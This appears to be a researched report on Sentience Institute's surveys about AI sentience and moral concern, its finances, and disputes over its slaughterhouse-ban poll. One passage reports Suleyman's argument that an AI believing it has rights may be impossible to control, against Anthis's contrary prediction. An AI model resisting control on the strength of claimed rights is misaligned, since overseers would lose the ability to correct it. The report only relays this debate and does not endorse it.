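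The survey answers are not evidence about whether any AI is sentient. The share of believers could rise from 17% to 70% without any change in the chatbots themselves. Anthis accepts this, and says most of his research is about what people think of an entity's sentience, which doesn't depend on whether the entity is sentient. The answers may also be an imprecise record of opinion, because Anthis has found in several studies that many people take "sentience" to mean self-awareness, and they may keep that meaning in mind even after reading the survey's definition. The survey can still show how the public might receive a law, a product or a claim like Lemoine's.

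### Which AIs people care about

Experiments can identify causes more directly than surveys can. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of a description at once and estimate how much each affects people's judgements. They showed 1,163 participants descriptions of AIs that varied on 11 features and asked how morally wrong it would be to harm the AIs. All 11 features increased moral concern. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from prosocial traits, including expressing emotion, recognising it in others, cooperating and making moral judgements.

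This finding supports Anthis's early worry that people would feel little sympathy for minds without faces. A friendly robot would easily win sympathy even if it felt nothing. However, the study measured reactions to written descriptions, and people may behave differently towards a system they use every day.

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues later studied such users in *Digital Companionship* (2025). They surveyed 202 people, half of them users of ChatGPT and half of Replika, an app marketed as a companion. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers also interviewed 30 heavy users. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT, so the two groups' uses overlapped more than the marketing suggests. Users liked human qualities such as emotional warmth, but also inhuman ones such as constant availability and endless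 patience.

Many of the enthusiasts in the study formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience or rights. Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood". It suggests that affection for an AI does not by itself lead people to include it in their moral circle, though a study of enthusiasts can't show how common the pattern is among ordinary users.

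People's judgements of one AI also spread to others. In two experiments that Anthis summarised in 2024, participants who read about an AI assistant doing something wrong thought worse of AIs in general. When the wrongdoer was human, participants thought worse of humans in general in only one of the experiments.

### From an AI rights movement to more measured talk

In 2023, during the rush of media interest after ChatGPT, Anthis published an opinion article in *The Hill* entitled "We Need an AI Rights Movement" and another in *Salon* calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. The first title is in tension with his own agenda of that March, which put research ahead of outreach, and with Harris's advice not to mobilise the public too early.

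Anthis has since described his aim differently, saying on the 2026 podcast that he wanted to make discussion of the subject more measured, not simply to draw more attention to it. He recalled that leaders in the field had agreed on something similar during a call, perhaps in 2023. If he has the year right, this caution dates from about the same time as the appeal for a movement, and the change is more in emphasis than in belief.

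Anthis now warns that attributing too little sentience to AI could lead people to be cruel to minds that matter, while attributing too much could lead them to divert resources from beings that can suffer to machines that can't. He also worries about AI researchers who form relationships with the systems they are building. He considers Lemoine well-intentioned but thinks the episode did net harm, because language models trained on human writing will produce text about having feelings whether or not they have any.

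Others think that talking about AI rights is itself dangerous. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, attacked the AI company Anthropic for training its Claude models to treat their own moral status as an open question. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argued that AIs are not conscious and that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. In 2023 Anthis had predicted nearly the opposite, that excluding AIs would make conflict more likely. Neither prediction has been properly tested, and the institute's surveys can't settle the question because they measure how humans respond to AIs, not how AIs respond to their treatment.

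### Budgets and present position

The institute's budget was small but grew as its focus shifted. It reported spending $85,363 in 2020, $109,825 in 2021, $154,362 in 2022 and $227,762 in 2023. Each figure covers spending only up to the date of that year's summary, so the full-year totals were probably somewhat higher. Research fell from 87% to 73% of spending over the period, while administration rose from 3% to 22%.

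In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which eliminated one of the two largest funders in effective altruism. The institute said that it and many similar groups were scrambling for money, and that it expected substantially less in the coming months. Its reported spending still rose by nearly half the next year. The collapse most clearly damaged its efforts to bring the field together. In July 2022 it had begun hosting calls between organizations working on digital minds, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. After a second call in January 2023, Sentience Institute reconsidered the format because interest had declined since FTX collapsed.

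Sentience Institute's recent projects include studies of prejudice against minds based on the material they run on, the effects of stories about AI, and reactions to robots in Japan. By late 2024, Anthis was writing that the focus on research had left little time for fundraising. Pauketat, who wrote the latest annual summary, asked donors to help keep the institute running.

Anthis still does research with the institute but now works mainly in universities. On the podcast he introduced himself as a full-time computer science researcher at Stanford, and his interests there include algorithmic fairness and using language models to simulate participants in social science studies. His most recent paper, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), lists him at Chicago and Stanford. It analyses millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with 57 interviews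 with AI professionals from 2021 and 2023, and identifies three recurring debates: how developers create AI, whether to speed up or slow down its development, and whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a digital mind.

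## How outsiders have tested, funded and judged the work

Sentience Institute's best-known result comes from its first survey, in October 2017. In *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, Anthis reported that 47% of US adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on animal farming. If that is what people want, animal groups that campaign for bigger cages are asking for much too little. Anthis suggested as much, writing that advocates "might be able to succeed with stronger proposals than they currently use", though he also warned that people tend to give pollsters answers that make them look good. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal charities, wrote in 2022 that the numbers, if accurate, could be strong support for bold ballot initiatives.

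### The poll and its replication

The polling company Ipsos supplied 1,094 adults, who read the sentence "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and chose one of six answers, from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree", or "No opinion". The survey did not explain what a slaughterhouse is or what a ban would mean for shoppers. The 47% support figure includes people who agreed only somewhat and excludes the 11% who had no opinion. Including them in the total lowers support to about 43%. Using its own method, the institute found 44.8% support in 2020 and 49.1% in 2021. Later authors who count everyone put support at about 39 to 43%.

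The result surprised the institute too. Anthis had registered a prediction, with 80% confidence, that support for banning slaughterhouses would fall between 15 and 42%. The result is also hard to reconcile with another answer in the same survey. A ban would take away most of the choice to eat animals, yet 97.5% of respondents with an opinion agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose.

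Norwood and Murray (2018) of Oklahoma State University repeated the institute's questions almost exactly in *Food Demand Survey* because the slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous" to them. They expected to find a fault in the survey or the sample, but 47% of their own respondents agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses, more than the 42% they attributed to the institute. The other answers were also close to the institute's.

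In the same survey, Norwood and Murray asked everyone who supported the ban whether they had known that livestock become meat in slaughterhouses, and that they could not eat meat without them. About 73% said yes. Norwood and Murray then counted the other 27% as opposed, which left 34% of all respondents in favour. They thought even this was too high, because earlier questions about discomfort with the food industry may have made people less favourable to meat than usual. But they concluded that the institute's number did not come from a biased sample or a flawed method. Most Americans, they wrote, eat meat and also dislike the idea of slaughterhouses.

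The follow-up question is a weak test of understanding, because anyone who had just agreed to a ban without thinking about meat had a good reason to say they had understood it. The trade news site Food Dive reported the replication as an apparent contradiction between what Americans say and what they eat. That coverage shows how striking the number was, but it isn't evidence that the number measures what voters would accept.

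### The Rethink Priorities experiment

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism, asked about slaughterhouses in a different way, because a replication with the same wording would repeat any distortion the wording caused. In *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, Neil Dullaghan reported a preregistered experiment from July 2022 with 700 US respondents recruited through Prolific.

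All 700 respondents read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, along with a short definition of "slaughterhouse". They then read an argument for each side. Supporters argued that killing animals is wrong and that there is no humane way to kill them for meat. Opponents argued that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that inhumane killing can be prevented without a ban. Respondents could support the policy, oppose it or say they didn't know.

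The two conditions differed only in that half of the respondents also had to explain their answer. Support was 7.9% among those respondents (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 14.0%) and 20.4% among the rest (11.0 to 34.7%).

The data are too thin to conclude that requiring people to give reasons cuts support by more than half. The two intervals overlap, and they are wide because the researchers weighted a fairly small sample to resemble the US population. Without the weights, the gap shrinks to 11.5% against 16.5%. In August and September, Rethink Priorities asked 2,698 more people the version that required reasons and found 15.7% support (13.0 to 18.8%), about twice the earlier 7.9%, with 67.7% opposed. Dullaghan suggested that the larger survey might have nudged people in a pro-animal direction, since many of its other questions were about rodent poison and animals. Even so, its result is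 more precise, and 16% is a better summary of this research than 8%.

The larger drop, from about 43% to 20% or less, is also hard to explain because only the request for reasons was randomised. The definition, the arguments, the mention of Congress, the answer options and the source of respondents all changed between the institute's survey and this one, so nobody can tell which of them contributed most to the drop. The institute later found that Prolific users and ordinary panel members give different answers about AI, and the same could be true of animals.

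In a further experiment, run in 2019 and published with a co-author in 2022, Norwood isolated one of these factors. Some respondents saw the institute's original sentence, and others saw it with the words "and will stop eating meat" added. In Dullaghan's quick tally of part of the data, which Norwood had not confirmed, 26% agreed with the original and 18% with the longer version, but 37% had no opinion on the original. Excluding those with no opinion, as the institute does, 42% agreed with the original, not far from the 2017 result, and 24% with the longer version.

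| Question about a slaughterhouse ban | Support among all respondents | Support without the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's sentence, 2017 | 43% | 47% |
| Institute's sentence, Norwood's 2019 sample | 26% | 42% |
| Same sentence plus "and will stop eating meat", 2019 | 18% | 24% |
| Arguments on both sides, 2022 experiment | 20% | 25% |
| Arguments and reasons required, 2022 experiment | 8% | 9% |
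| Arguments and reasons required, larger 2022 survey | 16% | 19% |

### What the two questions measure

Anthis replied under the forum version of the study on 10 November 2022. He welcomed the data and said the drop in support was about what he would have expected, though he admitted this was hard to judge in hindsight. He mainly argued that no wording of a poll question is objectively correct. He preferred simple statements, partly because they match what people have in mind when they read a poll result, and thought researchers should print the exact wording beside the percentage.

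Anthis also pointed out that presenting both sides does not always produce low support for a ban. The institute's 2021 survey described one group of people who want to ban all animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods, and another who want to keep the meat that consumers are used to. Respondents placed themselves between the two groups on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.12, on the side of the ban. This is a fair point about wording, but the survey's descriptions favoured the ban. The case for it included replacement foods and less harm to humans and animals, while the case against it offered little more than habit. Anthis himself called this wording much more favourable to a ban than Rethink Priorities' version. It is also impossible to tell from an average how many people would vote yes.

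Anthis then asked whether Dullaghan agreed that the polls and recent ballot results should move a typical farmed animal advocate towards more radical approaches. Dullaghan disagreed, saying that a finding of 16% support should encourage only someone who had expected almost none, and that many advocates had been relying on polls that showed far more. He thought the variation between well-run surveys was a reason not to draw strong conclusions about radical policies in general, and recommended testing specific proposals with several messages.

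Another commenter, writing as yaman, suggested that people hear "slaughterhouse" as a place where animals suffer and say they want such places gone, but withdraw their support once a question makes clear that these are the places where animals become meat. This would explain both sets of results. If so, the institute's sentence measures disapproval of how animals are treated, which is real and widespread. Rethink Priorities' question comes closer to measuring support for a law after voters have heard from its opponents, which is what advocates need to know when deciding whether to put a ban on the ballot.

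Even if the institute's question overstates support, it can still track changes in support, provided the overstatement stays about the same from year to year. Sentience Institute has continued to collect AFT data through 2025, producing a longer series than any single experiment can provide. The slaughterhouse figures from 2017, 2020 and 2021 show no clear trend.

### Votes on actual bans

Two American cities have since voted on slaughterhouses. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a citizens' group proposed a ban after Wholestone announced a $500 million pork plant. The ban lost 52% to 48% in November 2022, as SDPB reported in *Sioux Falls voters reject meatpacking plant ban* (2022). Anthis noted that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated support for the ban.

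The Sioux Falls result looks very close to the institute's 47%, but voters were deciding something much smaller. According to the city's *Slaughterhouse House Ordinance*, the measure covered only new plants inside the city, and existing ones could expand on their own sites. Nobody would have had to give up meat. Dullaghan also cited a report that the group behind the ban didn't object to slaughterhouses elsewhere but did not want one nearby.

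The change in support during the campaign is more informative than the final result. Ellis and Sneve (2022), in *Slaughterhouse vote marks improbable victory in Sioux Falls contest*, recalled that polls at the end of the summer had put support for the ban at more than 70%. Business leaders began campaigning against it in September, and by November support had fallen by more than 20 points. If support for even a popular local measure can fall that far in about two months, a poll taken before any campaign is a poor guide to the result.

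Denver's vote in November 2024 is the better comparison. The advocacy group Pro-Animal Future initiated Ordinance 309, which would have banned slaughterhouses in the city and closed the only one still operating, a lamb plant with 160 employees. About 65% of voters rejected it, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The group's proposed ban on most fur products also failed, with 58% against.

At 35%, support in Denver was well below the institute's 47% and about twice Rethink Priorities' 16%. Neither survey predicted this result or was meant to, since both covered the whole country and Denver is more liberal than most of it. The ordinance also threatened local jobs, but shops would still have sold lamb. Voters would have to give up far more under a national ban, so the Denver result probably overstates support for one. It counts against Anthis's suggestion that advocates could succeed with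 stronger proposals, at least if success means winning a vote soon. Advocates may still gain something from a losing campaign, such as publicity.

### What funders and evaluators thought

The poll also helped the institute raise money. The Animal Welfare Fund's first grant to the institute was $10,000, out of $150,000 it gave to seven groups. In EA Funds' *November 2017* grant report, the fund's manager wrote that the farmed animal movement needed more high-quality research and that the survey and the two founders were impressive. But the manager did not yet know whether the institute would meet that need, and called the money a "small experimental grant". The manager wrote this before Oklahoma State published its replication.

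The next grant was $70,000, enough to support one researcher for a year, although the institute could spend it as it wished. In EA Funds' *March 2018* report, the fund manager credited the institute with useful data, with case studies such as those on British antislavery and nuclear power, and with essays that spread ideas within effective altruism, including Anthis's argument for prioritizing moral circle expansion over AI alignment. The manager remained unsure whether any of this would bring about the moral circle expansion the institute sought. But the grant paid for a contribution to the animal movement within effective altruism, so it could still be a good grant even if the institute's larger theory was wrong.

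Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on risks from AI, gave the institute another $50,000 for general support in the first half of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which organised the round, asked five people to estimate the value of giving money to each applicant. Its process favours groups that at least one of the five is excited about, so a grant doesn't mean the panel as a whole agreed. The fund published no reasons for this grant. The sum was about a third of the institute's reported spending that year.

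Funders award grants based on what they expect from an organisation, often relying on a few documents and some confidence in its staff. In 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators instead examined how the institute had conducted the 2017 survey. It praised the institute for balancing the sample, registering the survey in advance, publishing the data and code, and not telling respondents who was asking. It also considered the survey one of the first to ask directly about ending animal farming, since earlier ones had asked mostly about welfare.

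The review's criticisms were mostly about wording and interpretation. The "personal choice" statement combined two claims, that diet is a private matter and that nobody may tell others what to eat, so agreement with it is hard to interpret. The survey did not define "slaughterhouse" or "animal farming". Anthis also attributed people's belief that they buy humane meat to a "psychological refuge effect", but he gave no reference for it, and the reviewer could not find it anywhere else.

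Animal Charity Evaluators' reviewer may have been too generous on two points. The reviewer counted the attention check as a strength because it removed careless respondents. The check, an instruction hidden in a question about donations to pick four dollars, disqualified 46.3% of the 2,438 people who submitted answers. Weighting can correct the remaining sample for age or education, but not for other differences between people who read long questions closely and those who don't. The reviewer also noted that 73% of respondents told Norwood and Murray they understood the ban, and took this as a reason to rule out ignorance as the main explanation. Dullaghan later gave good grounds for doubting that answer.

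Animal Charity Evaluators disclosed that Anthis had worked there as a researcher and that some of its staff were friends with staff at the institute. It said it did not think these ties had affected its impartiality. Its review covers one survey and does not rate the institute as a charity.

### Standing in digital minds research

The institute now works among better-known groups in research on digital minds. *Digital Minds in 2025*, by Lucius Caviola, Bradford Saad and Will Millership, describes Anthropic as the leader in the private sector. The company hired a researcher on AI welfare and had an outside group, Eleos AI Research, assess the welfare of one of its models. In 2026 the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reported two new organisations: Reciprocal Research, which runs experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds,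 which Caviola launched to study the social and political side of digital minds.

Cambridge Digital Minds overlaps most with the institute's work. Caviola and Saad have also surveyed 67 experts, who expected the total capacity for welfare among digital minds to grow rapidly once such minds exist. The institute specialises in studying public opinion, and its main asset is the years of AIMS data it has collected.

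Researchers in other fields have used some of that data. In a 2025 paper highlighted by the Digital Minds Newsletter, Justin Bullock and collaborators used the AIMS survey to study how trust and perceived risk affect people's views on regulating AI. They found broad support for regulation. However, Bullock is not a fully independent user of the data, because he co-wrote a report on AI safety with Pauketat and Anthis in 2023.

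The institute has also published in academic journals, including *Futures* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*, and more recently in journals of psychology, public policy and human-computer interaction. Peer review means that specialists found the methods and reasoning good enough to publish. Reviewers rarely collect new data, so peer review is a weaker check than Norwood and Murray's check of the slaughterhouse poll. The closest equivalent for the AIMS survey is the institute's own comparison of panel and Prolific respondents.

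Most criticism has addressed the field as a whole. Mark MacCarthy argued in an article for the Brookings Institution that other problems deserve scarce resources more than the moral status of AI does. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI and that developers should avoid creating the appearance of it. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. None of them assessed the institute's surveys, which would be useful to Suleyman's side too, since he worries about what people will believe.

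Dullaghan's objection to the slaughterhouse poll applies more directly to those surveys. The AIMS survey defines its main terms, but its respondents also rate short statements without reading arguments for or against them. An experiment like the one from 2022 could show how many supporters of a ban on sentient AI would still support it after reading what they might have to give up.
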